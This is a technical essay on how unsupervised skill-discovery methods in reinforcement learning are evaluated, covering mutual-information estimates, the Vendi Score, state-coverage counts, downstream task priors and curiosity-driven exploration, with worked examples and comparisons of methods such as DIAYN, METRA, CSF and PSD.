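An evaluator can reuse the discriminator from training or train a new one. The policy was trained to produce the cues that the old one relies on, and the old one may also lag behind the policy's latest version, which lowers the score. A new discriminator avoids both problems but must be tested on episodes it was not trained on. Robot states hardly ever repeat exactly, so a large network could memorise which code went with each recorded state and score perfectly even on ten identical skills. The bound holds for the true average over states, so a score measured on memorised data can exceed the real mutual information.

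Memorisation also affects training. Lintunen describes how an expressive discriminator can overfit the near-random skills that an agent starts with, which gives the policy an irregular reward and can leave it with less diverse skills. *Spectral normalisation*, a constraint that keeps the discriminator's output from changing too abruptly between similar states, helps against this. In *BRAXLINES* (Gu, Diaz and colleagues, 2021), adding it to DIAYN substantially improved both mutual information and state entropy on a simulated ant and a humanoid. If only one of two methods being compared uses this constraint, that difference could determine the result.

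How well skills can be told apart also depends on the discriminator's input. If the state contains only positions, a discriminator that receives one state at a time cannot distinguish walking clockwise round a circle from walking anticlockwise. VALOR, another method in this family, gives the discriminator a sequence of states instead.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, tried to measure how similar two behaviours were by training a new discriminator to tell them apart. Their method, Deep RLSP, reconstructs a behaviour from a few snapshots of it. They took two half-cheetah skills found by DADS, jumping forward in big leaps and balancing on one leg, and used several methods to imitate each skill from 1, 10 or 50 states. For every imitation, they trained a small network to distinguish five-step pieces of it from pieces of the original. The slower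 the network learned, the more alike the two behaviours were supposed to be.

The learning curves hardly differed, even though two simplified methods produced imitations that looked extremely bad on video. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the measure was "not actually a good metric" and judged the skills by watching them.

That test compared an imitation with one original, whereas skill discovery requires telling apart a whole set of skills, but the same difficulty probably applies. A discriminator needs only one reliable cue, so it may separate two behaviours almost as quickly when they differ in one detail as when they have nothing in common. High accuracy then shows that skills differ, but not by how much.

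### Estimating mutual information by counting

Gu and colleagues avoid the discriminator altogether in Braxlines, a toolkit for training simulated robots. They point out that discriminator rewards, besides drifting during training, have different scales for discrete and continuous codes. Their "particle-based" estimate starts from one or two features of the state, such as horizontal speed, which the evaluator divides into cells. The evaluator then

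1. draws N skill codes and runs several episodes with each;
2. counts how often each skill visits each cell and calculates the entropy of those counts, hₙ;
3. pools the counts of all skills and calculates their entropy, h;
4. subtracts the average hₙ from h.

The result estimates H(S) − H(S|Z). It is high if the skills together cover many speeds while each one keeps to a few.

This estimate can overstate how different the skills are when there is little data. With only one recorded state per skill, every hₙ is 0, and the estimate can reach its maximum even if all the skills are the same. More data or wider cells reduce this error, but wider cells also hide real differences between skills that fall in the same cell. With many features, the method becomes impractical because the number of cells grows too fast for the data to fill them.

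The choice of features had a larger effect in the published results. Gu and colleagues trained one version of DIAYN to make skills recognisable by velocity and another to make them recognisable by the full state. They compared both with a goal-conditioned agent, whose code is a target velocity. They scored all three on velocity and averaged the scores over ten runs.

| Robot | Agent | Mutual information | State entropy |
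|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | DIAYN, velocity | 1.82 | 5.16 |
| Half-cheetah | DIAYN, full state | 0.49 | 5.52 |
| Half-cheetah | Goal-conditioned | 1.63 | 5.31 |
| Ant | DIAYN, velocity | 1.12 | 5.56 |
| Ant | DIAYN, full state | 0.03 | 5.04 |
| Ant | Goal-conditioned | 1.22 | 6.07 |

Gu and colleagues report that the ant that scored 0.03 learned to hold slightly different poses, which a count of velocities cannot detect, so its score does not mean that its skills were indistinguishable. The two agents trained to control velocity were also scored on velocity. This test is still sensible for a user who wants an ant that walks in several directions, but it is weak evidence of which training objective produces more distinguishable behaviour in general.

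On the half-cheetah, the full-state agent had the highest entropy and the lowest mutual information. Its speed varied a great deal, but the code predicted it poorly. Its lead in entropy over the goal-conditioned agent was only slightly larger than the variation between runs, while the gap in mutual information was several times that variation.

Gu and colleagues also calculated mutual information separately for 30 features of the ant's state. Compared with training on the full state, training on velocity gave the code more influence over one of the body's rotation angles but less over its height and other angles. Separate values are more useful than one total because a reader can check whether the skills differ in ways that matter for the intended use.

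A code may itself consist of several numbers, and *disentanglement scores* measure what each contributes. The scores that Gu and colleagues describe, SEPIN@k and WSEPIN, start from

I(S_T; Zᵢ | Z≠ᵢ)

which is the information that the i-th number gives about the final state S_T once all the other numbers are known. SEPIN@k averages the k highest values, and WSEPIN takes a weighted sum. Suppose that a code has two numbers, one of which sets the robot's direction while the other does nothing. The total mutual information may look healthy, but the second number's value is 0. These scores were among those used to evaluate IBOL. Like mutual information, they take no account of how far apart the outcomes are.

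### The Vendi Score

The *Vendi Score*, which Lintunen adapted from work on the diversity of data samples, replaces recognition with a graded similarity. The evaluator picks a function that gives each pair of skills a similarity, with 1 for identical skills, and enters the values in a matrix K. For n skills, the score is

VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n and the logarithm is natural. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can be treated like probabilities, and the formula is the exponential of their entropy. It ranges from 1, when all skills are the same, to n, when no two have anything in common.

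For two skills with similarity a, the matrix is

K = [1 a; a 1]

with the semicolon separating its rows. The eigenvalues of K/2 are (1 + a)/2 and (1 − a)/2. If a is 0, they are both 0.5 and the score is 2. If a is 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is exp(0.562), or 1.75. If a is 1, they are 1 and 0, and the score is 1.

Lintunen tested the score on two sets of eight skills, using overlap as the similarity. To measure the overlap between two skills, the procedure draws a sphere around each recorded state of a skill, reaching to one of that state's near neighbours, and treats the combined spheres as the skill's region. It then finds the share of each skill's states that lie in the other's region and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares, which is an F₁ score. Untrained, random skills scored 2.646 out of a possible 8, and skills trained to maximise mutual information scored 7.617.

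This shows that the score responds to training, but measuring similarity by overlap favours skills trained to be recognisable. Rewarding skills for being recognisable pushes them into separate areas, and overlap measures how separate those areas are. Another similarity function could give the opposite result. One that Lintunen uses elsewhere compares only how widely skills spread. Eight skills that cover equally large areas in different places would score 8 on overlap and 1 on spread.

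Even for a single pair of skills, the function and its units can determine whether the skills count as distinct. Suppose that two skills go in the same direction, with average positions 1 metre and 3 metres from the origin. These numbers are made up for illustration, but the functions below are among those in Lintunen's work.

| Similarity function | Similarity | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the angle between average positions | 1 | 1.00 |
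| exp(−distance), in metres | 0.14 | 1.98 |
| exp(−distance), in kilometres | 0.998 | 1.01 |

Negative cosine similarities can also make the score misleading. Two skills that run in exactly opposite directions have a similarity of −1, which gives eigenvalues of 0 and 1 and a score of 1, as if the skills were identical. Rescaling the cosine to lie between 0 and 1 corrects this. Lintunen mentions that some similarity functions need rescaling, and an evaluator should check for negative values before using the formula.

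Lintunen regards the freedom to choose a similarity function as the purpose of the Vendi Score, since most other metrics fix one idea of diversity. A user who states the function can compare two methods under the same definition, provided the methods have similar numbers of skills. This reasonably answers the charge of hidden bias, but it does not tell users which function to choose. Lintunen also has not tested whether skills with a high Vendi Score help with later tasks. The same work introduces VendiRL, which trains agents directly on the score. For those agents, a high score under the similarity function used in training shows only that training succeeded.

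### When discriminability is the right measure

Telling skills apart matters most when somebody has to command them. If an operator chooses among eight behaviours by pressing one of eight buttons, each button should do something different and do it reliably. Mutual information falls if two buttons have the same effect or if one button has a different effect each time. Much the same applies when a higher-level controller selects frozen skills. Recognising every skill matters less for an agent that will explore a building or adapt one skill to a single task.

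The evaluator should measure discriminability on the features that the user wants to control. If the skills are meant to set a robot's direction, skills that differ only in the angle of a knee should count as the same. The evaluator should report those features and the discriminator or cells used. Repeating the calculation with a different network or cell size shows whether the ranking of agents depends on that choice.

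Skills that are easy to recognise may still not include one that produces the outcome a user wants. The Latent Goal Reaching test in Gu and colleagues checks for this by picking a target state, using the discriminator to find the code that fits it best, running that skill and measuring how far the robot ends up from the target. On the half-cheetah, the goal-conditioned agent averaged −0.29 and the velocity version of DIAYN averaged −0.49, where 0 is perfect, although DIAYN had the higher mutual information. The results varied too much between runs to show which agent was better at this, but DIAYN had only eight codes, so it could not have matched every target speed, however easily its skills could be told apart.

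## Measuring how much of the state space is covered

Skills that are easy to tell apart may still visit very few states. State coverage measures this directly by counting the grid cells that the agent enters. The calculation needs no trained network, so a weak or overfitted discriminator cannot distort it. But the evaluator must choose the features, the cell size, the region in which cells count and the trajectories to include, and any of these choices can change which agent scores highest.

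### What goes into the count

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) describes the state of a simulated ant with 29 numbers but bases its coverage score on only two of them, the ant's x and y position on the floor. With ten intervals for each number, a grid over all 29 would have 10²⁹ cells, while 48 test episodes of 200 steps produce only about 9,600 states. Nearly every state would fall in its own cell, so any agent that kept moving would score close to the maximum.

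A cell counts once, whether the robot crosses it in a single step or spends half the episode there. The entropy of the visited states, unlike coverage, depends on how long the agent spends in each state and is highest when it divides its time evenly.

Park, Rybkin and Levine use three versions of the score, which count different trajectories. *Policy coverage* counts 48 episodes of the current policy, run with random skills and deterministic actions. *Queue coverage* counts the latest 100,000 training trajectories, and *total coverage* counts every training trajectory so far.

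Suppose an agent on a ring of 100 cells explores one quarter of the ring until it is familiar, moves on to the next quarter, and forgets how to get back. After a full circuit, its total coverage is 100%, but its policy coverage is 25%. Total coverage can never fall during training, even if the policy gets worse. It suits someone who wants the recorded data, perhaps to train another agent, but using the skills requires policy coverage, because the agent cannot repeat what it has forgotten.

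The number of test episodes also affects measured coverage. An agent with 16 fixed skills and no randomness in its actions largely repeats itself after 16 episodes, while an agent whose code can take any value in a range may do something new in each of 48 episodes.

### Four long paths and one small square

Cell size alone can reverse a ranking. In a constructed example, one robot has four skills, each of which walks 20 metres in a straight line, to the north, south, east or west. A second robot never leaves a square of 8 by 8 metres but visits every part of it. Ignoring the starting cell that the four paths share, the counts are:

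| Cell width | Four 20 m paths | 8 m square |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 40 | 16 |
| 1 m | 80 | 64 |
| 0.5 m | 160 | 256 |
| 0.25 m | 320 | 1,024 |

Halving the cell width doubles the number of cells along a line but quadruples the number in an area. At a width of 0.8 metres, each of the two robots covers 100 cells.

Both rankings are valid, because the first robot is better prepared to reach a distant wall and the second to stop at a chosen spot in a small room. If the evaluator knows how precisely the robot will need to position itself in later tasks, that precision is a sensible cell width. Otherwise, it is safer to report the counts at several widths and check whether the ranking stays the same.

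The choice of region affects the score in a similar way. If only cells inside the 8-metre square count, and the four paths start at its centre, the first robot's score at a width of 1 metre drops from 80 to 16, while the second robot's stays at 64.

### How METRA's reward leads to long journeys

METRA's reward was a response to the weakness of mutual information, which ignores how far apart the skills are. Mutual information compares the distribution of states and skills that occur together, p(s,z), with the distribution that would result if they were unrelated, p(s)p(z). Park, Rybkin and Levine keep this comparison but measure the difference with the *Wasserstein distance*:

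I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z))

This is roughly the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the distance it moves. Skills therefore score higher when they end farther apart.

To calculate it, Park, Rybkin and Levine use a standard result, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

I_W(S;Z) = max over f of { E_p(s,z)[f(s,z)] − E_p(s)p(z)[f(s,z)] }

The function f scores each pair of state and skill. The best f gives high scores to pairs that occur together and low scores to random pairs, but two scores may not differ by more than the distance between the pairs. Park, Rybkin and Levine set f(s,z) = φ(s)ᵀz, where φ is METRA's encoder and its output has the same dimension as the skill code z, and they consider only the last state of the episode, s_T. If the codes average to zero, the second term vanishes and E[φ(s_T)ᵀz] remains.

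The starting state s₀ does not depend on the code, so subtracting φ(s₀)ᵀz makes no difference on average. The change in the encoding over the whole episode is the sum of the changes at each step:

φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) = Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))

The training program can therefore pay out the objective one step at a time, which gives the METRA reward introduced earlier:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z

Without a further condition, the encoder could raise this reward indefinitely by multiplying all its outputs. METRA therefore requires

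‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1

for any two states that are one step apart. States that are k steps apart can then differ by at most k in the encoding. In other words, the distance in the encoding cannot exceed the *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps in which the agent can get from one state to the other.

The reward favours travelling far and fast. In an episode of 200 steps with a code of length 1, the total reward, ignoring discounting, is at most the temporal distance between the first state and the last. If the robot can get into any posture within 10 steps, changing its posture can earn at most 10 over the whole episode, while running in a straight line at full speed can earn up to 200. A robot that takes 200 steps to reach a place it could have reached in 50 earns at most 50, and one that returns exactly to its initial state earns nothing.

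When Park, Rybkin and Levine trained METRA with two-dimensional encodings on the ant and on a humanoid that learns from images, the encoder learned to represent the robot's x and y position. METRA's training objective thus overlaps with x–y coverage, although it doesn't specify those coordinates. The coordinates did have to be observable, so for the robots that learn from images, the researchers coloured the floor to let the agent infer its position.

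Other *distance-maximising methods* use a similar reward with a different distance. LSD, an earlier method, uses the Euclidean distance between states. This also tends to favour travel, because a robot's position can change by many metres but its joint angles by only a few radians. However, LSD did not learn to move around from images, where pixel differences are a poor measure of how far apart two places are. CSD uses a distance that reflects how hard a change is to control.

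### The coverage tests for METRA

Park, Rybkin and Levine tested METRA on five simulated environments. The ant and half-cheetah received their states as numbers, while a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen learned from images. Outside the kitchen, they counted the one-unit-wide cells the agent visited, along x for the half-cheetah and across x and y for the others. In the kitchen, they counted how many of six tasks the agent happened to complete, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. They compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, which they divided into groups, and used a different measure for each group.

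| Rivals | Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, CIC, DIAYN, DADS | Learning skills | Policy coverage |
| ICM, RND, APT, APS, LBS, Plan2Explore | Exploring | Total coverage; in the kitchen, queue and policy coverage |
| LEXA, LSD, DIAYN | Reaching goals | Final distance to the goal; in the kitchen, tasks completed |

In most environments, METRA covered more of the state space than both the skill-learning and the exploration methods. The coverage curves show 95% confidence intervals over eight runs per method. METRA was also the only method that learned to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid around from images.

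The researchers switched measures in the kitchen environment because most methods had reached the maximum total coverage, so the scores could not rank them. Looking for another measure was reasonable, but the new ones test whether the agent still completes the tasks, which favors METRA over methods that stop seeking out states once they are familiar. The tie also showed that most methods had completed all six tasks at some point. Recording how long each agent took to do so would have separated the methods while still measuring total coverage.

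The exploration methods also used different underlying learning algorithms, so Park, Rybkin and Levine compared them with METRA at equal computing time. They acknowledge that METRA could use its data more efficiently. A comparison at equal numbers of environment steps might therefore favour METRA less.

### What a novelty method can score on position

An agent rewarded for novelty may keep finding new states without leaving the x–y cell where it started. Suppose a robot has eight joints and we divide the range of each into ten intervals, which gives 100 million postures. At one new posture per step, the robot would need 500,000 episodes of 200 steps to try them all, and it could stay in one x–y cell throughout. On a grid of joint angles, its coverage would be much higher than that of a robot that walks in 48 directions with the same gait.

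Park, Rybkin and Levine explain the exploration methods' low scores on the ant in much the same way, since its joint angles and positions have practically endless combinations. They describe the resulting behaviour as mostly chaotic and random. But on their coverage measure for the ant, an agent that systematically works through new postures would score about the same as one that twitches at random, because both stay in roughly the same place.

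There is still a good case for measuring coverage by position. METRA argues that covering the whole state space is infeasible and aims to cover a small but important part of it. Most users would probably prefer a robot that can cross a room to one that has tried many postures in one spot. Total coverage was also the more generous measure for the competing exploration methods, since it counts every place they ever visited. The comparison was similarly generous to CIC, a skill-learning method, which was given codes of 64 numbers because it covered more ground with these than with 2 or 4.

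METRA also did best or nearly best on five later tasks, in which a new controller chose among the frozen skills. This evidence doesn't depend on the coverage metric, but four of the tasks required the robot to reach certain places and the fifth required it to jump over hurdles along a track. The results support the claim that METRA's skills are useful for getting around, but they are little evidence of how useful the skills are for tasks in which the robot should stay where it is.

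### A dispute over why METRA works

High coverage does not settle why a method explores well. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that mutual information can largely explain METRA's success after all. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.)

Zheng and colleagues show that METRA's implementation enforces its distance constraint only on average rather than for every pair of neighbouring states. After 20 million training steps on the ant, the average squared length of a step in the encoding was 0.9884, close to the limit of 1, but individual steps varied. The argument that k steps can change the encoding by at most k therefore does not hold strictly in practice. They also show that METRA's encoder objective approximates a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and state transitions.

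What differs is the reward for the policy. Writing v for the change in the encoding, φ(s′) − φ(s), the full bound would give the reward

vᵀz − log E[exp(vᵀz′)]

where z′ is a code drawn at random. METRA keeps only the first term. The effect is easiest to see if the code is a single number, 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the step goes in the right direction.

| Size of the step v | Reward from the full bound | Reward from the first term alone |
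|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 5 |

The full bound levels off at log 2, or about 0.69, which is the one bit of information needed to identify which of two equally likely skills is in use. Once the skills are easy to tell apart, a longer step adds almost no reward. Without the second term, which Zheng and colleagues call the "anti-exploration" term, the reward keeps growing with step size.

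Zheng and colleagues built their method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), on this analysis. It trains the encoder on the mutual-information bound, without METRA's distance constraint, and rewards the policy with only the bound's first term. Over ten runs, CSF matched METRA's coverage on the half-cheetah and the humanoid. The two methods performed about equally well across all the tests, though METRA was slightly better at reaching goals with the humanoid.

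They also changed one component at a time and measured the ant's x–y coverage. METRA did just as well when they replaced its encoder objective with the mutual-information bound, but CSF failed to discover skills when they put the anti-exploration term back into its reward. This supports their view that leaving out that term matters more than the Wasserstein distance. However, "failed" here means that the ant covered little ground. Its skills might still have been easy to tell apart, as earlier mutual-information methods suggest, but the coverage score doesn't measure that.

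### Coverage in work from 2025 and 2026

Some useful behaviour requires no travel. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (PSD; Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025) trains robots to repeat a movement at different tempos. PSD gives the policy a number L and rewards it for movements that repeat every 2L steps. An encoder places the states on a circle of diameter L, and the reward is highest when each step advances the robot around the circle by the amount that completes a lap in 2L steps. With L = 20, the ant robot completed about five cycles in 200 steps. A robot that jogs on the spot at ten different tempos could satisfy this objective perfectly while covering only one floor cell.

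Park, Cho and colleagues therefore compared methods by the frequencies of their skills rather than by coverage. They ran 16 skills from each method, reduced every recorded trajectory to one dimension and calculated its dominant frequencies. PSD's skills spanned a wide range of frequencies, while those of METRA and CSD tended to cluster in narrow bands. This measure overlaps with PSD's training objective much as x–y coverage overlaps with METRA's, so each method looks best on the measure its developers chose.

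On later tasks, PSD received an extra reward for moving forward, and Park, Cho and colleagues gave every other method in the comparison the same reward for fairness. PSD then had the highest average score on all four tasks. On the half-cheetah's hurdle course, it averaged 3.8 against 1.9 for METRA, over ten runs that varied a lot. The result suggests that varied timing helps a robot that is already moving forward. It does not show that PSD would have learned to travel without the extra reward, as METRA does.

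PSD and METRA can also be combined. When Park, Cho and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and added the rewards, however, all the skills collapsed into one fast movement with a short period, because METRA's reward is highest for fast movements. They solved this by giving each encoder the other method's code as an extra input. The collapse shows that an objective that favours travel can reduce another kind of variety, which x–y coverage would not measure.

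*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) also counts floor cells, but within a restricted region. Its method, GISD, adds knowledge of the robot's symmetry to METRA. An ant that has learned to walk north, for instance, can rotate the same skill to walk east, south or west. In the constructed example above, learning one 20-metre path would give the ant all four, and coverage would rise from 20 cells to 80.

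For the ant, Chang and colleagues report the share of cells visited in a square that extends from −30 to 30 along both axes. They chose these limits to exclude areas the robot can't reach in their later tasks. In METRA's version of the task, the robot has to reach four goals in succession, each at most 7.5 units away along either axis, so it has to travel at most 30 units along each. The restriction is sensible if those are the tasks the user cares about, but it makes coverage less independent of the task results. If an agent walks 50 units from the center along one axis, the last 20 add nothing to its score.

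GISD covered more of the square than METRA, the only method it was compared with, and did better on the later tasks. It also covered more ground with a four-legged robot that learns from images. These coverage tests had only four runs for the ant and five for the robot. For the robot, Chang and colleagues replaced METRA's floor with one whose colour depends only on the distance from the centre, so that mirror images would look alike. They think the new floor still reveals the robot's position, but it could make directions harder to tell apart, which might put METRA at a disadvantage.

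Even within one study, the cell counts for different robots may not be comparable. Park, Oh and colleagues use cubic cells for their simulated fish that are a hundredth as wide as the cells for their other moving robots. GenDa, the data-efficient method they published in July 2026, had the best coverage in all their environments over four runs. These included a simulated dog with 226 numbers in its state, for which the other methods learned little.

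Park, Oh and colleagues nevertheless call high coverage during training necessary but insufficient for skills that work in a wide range of tasks. "Necessary" may be too strong, since some tasks, such as tapping out a rhythm, don't require a robot to cross the room. There is better evidence that high coverage is insufficient. During training, their robots always started from the same point. When the researchers moved the starting point of a METRA agent, the same skill codes produced different paths. On a task with random goals, controllers using METRA's skills moved the humanoid to the goal in 52% of episodes from the usual starting point but in only 4% from random ones. With GenDa, the success rates were 83% and 68%.

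A similar problem arose when the floor changed colour. Park, Oh and colleagues trained the image-based four-legged robot with and without the component that discourages the policy from relying on the robot's absolute position. On the original floor, the two versions scored 331 and 335, apparently in cells covered. On floors of a single unfamiliar colour, the version with the component still scored 268, while the other fell to 137. An evaluator who tested them only on the original floor would have judged them equally good. Repeating the count from several starting points and with a changed background would have revealed the difference before any later task.

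## Choosing the tasks for a downstream test

Coverage and discriminability each reward a property that some method was built to produce. A test on later tasks seems to avoid this problem because it scores the agent on a reward that no method received during unsupervised training. Eysenbach and colleagues argued in 2018 that skills learned without knowledge of the task can serve many tasks, which makes such a test look like a neutral comparison of methods.

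The evaluator has to choose the tasks, and that choice can favour one method as much as any metric can. A list of running tasks favours agents trained to travel, such as METRA's. If the tasks involve holding a pose, an agent that has learned static postures may already have the right one. This overlap between tasks and training is harder to notice than a biased metric, because papers report every result as "return".

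### The task prior

One can write any list of tasks as a probability distribution β over reward functions, the *task prior*. A list of ten equally weighted tasks gives each of them a probability of 0.1 and every other task 0. The agent's score is then its expected return on a task drawn from β:

score = E_r∼β [ V_r(π_z) ]

Here r is the task's reward function, π_z is the skill the agent uses for that task, and V_r(π_z) is the skill's expected total reward.

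The three agents on the ring show how much the score depends on the reward rule. Suppose each task has a goal cell drawn uniformly from the 100 cells, and the agent uses its best skill for each goal. The test can give a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on the goal, or it can count a success if the agent reaches the goal at least once.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step, mean over goals | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
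| Reward per step, worst goal | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Goals touched at least once | 4% | 100% | 100% |

Agent A earns the maximum score on four goals and nothing on the other 96, while agent C spends 4% of its time at the goal in each of the 100 tasks. Their mean scores are equal, although hardly any user would consider them interchangeable. If an agent only has to touch the goal to succeed, B matches C and A falls far behind.

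Changing how often each goal comes up also changes the ranking. If the goal lies on one of A's four cells with probability p, A's mean return is p, while B and C still earn 0.02 and 0.04 wherever the goal is. Under a uniform draw, p is 0.04 and A ties with C, so any prior that makes A's cells even slightly more likely puts A first.

### Training directly for the task prior

If the tasks define the score, one could train the agent for them. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, works out how to do this for zero-shot agents, which receive the reward function only at test time. The *zero-shot loss* is the score above with a minus sign:

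ℓ(Φ, π) = −E_r∼β [ V_r(π_z) ], with z = Φ(r)

Φ is a rule that turns a reward function into a code z. With unlimited memory, the agent could store the best policy for every possible reward. In practice, z is a short list of numbers, so many rewards share a code and therefore a policy.

Ollivier proves that the best policy for a code maximises the average of all the rewards that share it. Suppose two tasks share a code. One gives a reward of 1 per step at the left end of a corridor and comes up 60% of the time, and the other gives 1 per step at the right end. The average reward is 0.6 at the left end and 0.4 at the right, so the best policy is to go left and stay there. Ignoring the journey, this policy earns 0.6 per step on average but nothing on the second task. Splitting its time equally between the two ends would earn 0.5 per step on each task, which is a lower mean but a much better worst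 case.

Ollivier makes training possible by assuming priors that contain as little information about the tasks as possible. In the main analysis, the agent calculates z from *features* φ(s), learned numbers that describe a state. The simplest case has one feature and an agent that can reach any state and stay there.

| Prior | A typical task | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | An independent random reward in every state | To compare the rewards in two states and go to the better one |
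| Dirichlet | Random rewards that are similar in neighbouring states | The same, with the two states far apart |
| Goal-reaching | A reward in one random state | To give every state its own code and go to whichever is the goal |
| Scattered | Random positive or negative rewards in several states | Approaches the white-noise case as the number of rewarded states grows |

The first two rows show what Ollivier calls overspecialisation. During training, the policy visits states where φ(s)ᵀz is high, and the program then raises φ(s)ᵀz in those states. A small initial preference for two states grows until the feature is zero everywhere else. This agent is optimal for the prior, so the training has not failed. Ollivier argues that if the result is undesirable, the prior does not match the tasks people care about.

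The same effect appears on the ring. If each cell's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each agent chooses the skill with the highest average reward, the expected returns are 1.03 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.21 for C. Any single skill earns 0 on average, so these returns come entirely from choosing among skills. A chooses among four individual cells, whose rewards differ a lot, while C chooses among averages over 25 cells, in which high and low rewards largely cancel out. Although this prior over rewards was meant to favour nothing in particular, it gives a large advantage to A, which stands still.

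VISR trains a policy for each code and learns features that make the code recognisable from the states the policy visits. The method was not derived from performance on later tasks, but Ollivier shows that it almost minimises the zero-shot loss for white-noise rewards, differing only in how it scales the codes and features. A benchmark of independent random rewards would therefore score VISR on nearly the same objective it was trained on.

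Ollivier suggests mixing priors or subtracting a penalty for uneven performance across tasks. With a white-noise prior, the penalty amounts to making the agent spread its time over more states. Ollivier considers it unclear how much mixing would help.

In some settings the prior matters less. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) found that the same features were optimal for reaching random goals, for dense random rewards and for scattered random rewards. This result assumes that training strongly penalises departures from a reference policy, and that penalty probably rules out policies that go to one state and stay there.

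Agents trained without an explicit prior still favour some tasks. Jajoo, Sikchi and Agarwal (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that zero-shot agents of this type are near-optimal only for rewards in the *span* of their features, that is, weighted sums of the features. Suppose an agent on the ring has four features, one for each quarter, that record whether it is in that quarter. It can represent "stay in the northern quarter" exactly. It can only approximate a reward of 1 on a single cell, as a reward of 0.04 on each of the 25 cells in that cell's quarter, so it may stop on any of them. The agent would look perfect on a test with quarter-sized goals but score about 0.04 on one with single-cell goals.

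### What mutual-information skills are optimal for

One can also avoid choosing a prior by asking how the agent would do on the worst possible task. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses this approach to determine whether skills that maximise I(S;Z) are optimal in any sense. The answer depends on how the agent uses the skills.

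Each policy has a state distribution ρ(s), the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. All the achievable distributions form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one optimal policy lies at a corner, and every corner is optimal for some such reward. Skills that maximise mutual information lie at corners, so each is optimal for some task.

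However, the learned skills are usually too few to cover every corner of the polytope. Under a mild condition on the polytope's shape, maximising mutual information yields at most |S| distinct skills, while the polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to 1,024 corners. In one example with three states, the method found only two skills. An agent that simply uses its best existing skill can therefore be suboptimal on many tasks, and adding more codes will not help beyond a certain point.

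The positive result concerns the average of the skills, ρ(s), as a starting point for adaptation:

min over ρ, max over r of { min over ρ* of [ regret(ρ*, r) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ) ] } = max I(S;Z)

An adversary sees the starting point ρ and picks the worst reward r. The agent then moves to a new distribution ρ*. Its penalty is the *regret*, which is the return it loses compared with the best policy, plus the size of the move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The starting point with the lowest worst-case penalty is the average of the skills that maximise mutual information. Maximising mutual information pushes the skills apart, but it also moves their average closer to the farthest achievable policy, which makes the average a good starting point.

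On the ring, the averages of B and C are both uniform over the 100 cells, which is the optimal starting point if an agent can reach and hold any cell. Agent A's average covers only four cells, and adaptation in the theorem cannot add others, because it multiplies the time spent in each state by a factor that depends on the reward. Yet A has as much mutual information as C and more than B. An agent limited to four skills can therefore have the highest mutual information possible with that many skills and still be a very poor starting point. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows as many skills as the method needs. Here the maximum is 6.64 bits and requires 100 skills, one standing on each cell.

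The proof assumes a finite number of states, rewards that depend only on the state, and networks that make no approximation errors. It also assumes that the agent can directly and exactly set how much time it spends in each state, without collecting data or working out which network weights to change. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine call this model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". The theorem is therefore a weak reason to expect a high I(S;Z) to predict results in a benchmark that fine-tunes a network on a few tasks.

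Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) continued this line of work in *Task Adaptation from Skills* by replacing the information measure with a Wasserstein distance. They also proposed an algorithm, PWSEP, that removes one limitation because it can in theory discover every policy that might be an optimal starting point. An evaluator still has to test whether a trained network comes close to doing so.

### Curiosity and the design of video games

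Some results seem to suggest that the choice of tasks hardly matters, because unsupervised agents learn to do what people want anyway. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They also removed the end-of-episode signal, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score.

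Game scores rose anyway. The agent built by Burda and colleagues predicted features of the next screen instead of its raw pixels. It scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games when the features were trained to reveal which action it had taken, and in 70% when they came from a network that kept its random initial weights. In Super Mario Bros., the agent discovered 11 levels in a run with 2,048 parallel copies of the game.

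Beating a random agent is easy, but the agent was often recognisably playing the game. In Breakout, each brick removed earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores a wall of bricks that the agent has seen many times, so it avoids losing.

Burda and colleagues called the game score "just a proxy" for exploration and did not conclude that curiosity leads to useful behaviour everywhere. They suggested that score rises with exploration because designers lay out games to lead players from one new thing to the next. This link would not hold in a game where players must do repetitive work to reach the rewards. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than a random one. The researchers had no good score for a simulated ant on a racetrack, because the standard reward measures progress along the track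 and a curious ant may walk in any direction.

They then built a case where an agent can find novelty without making progress. A maze had nine rooms and a reward only in the last one. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal. If the television has eight equally likely channels, each change carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, however good the agent's predictions become.

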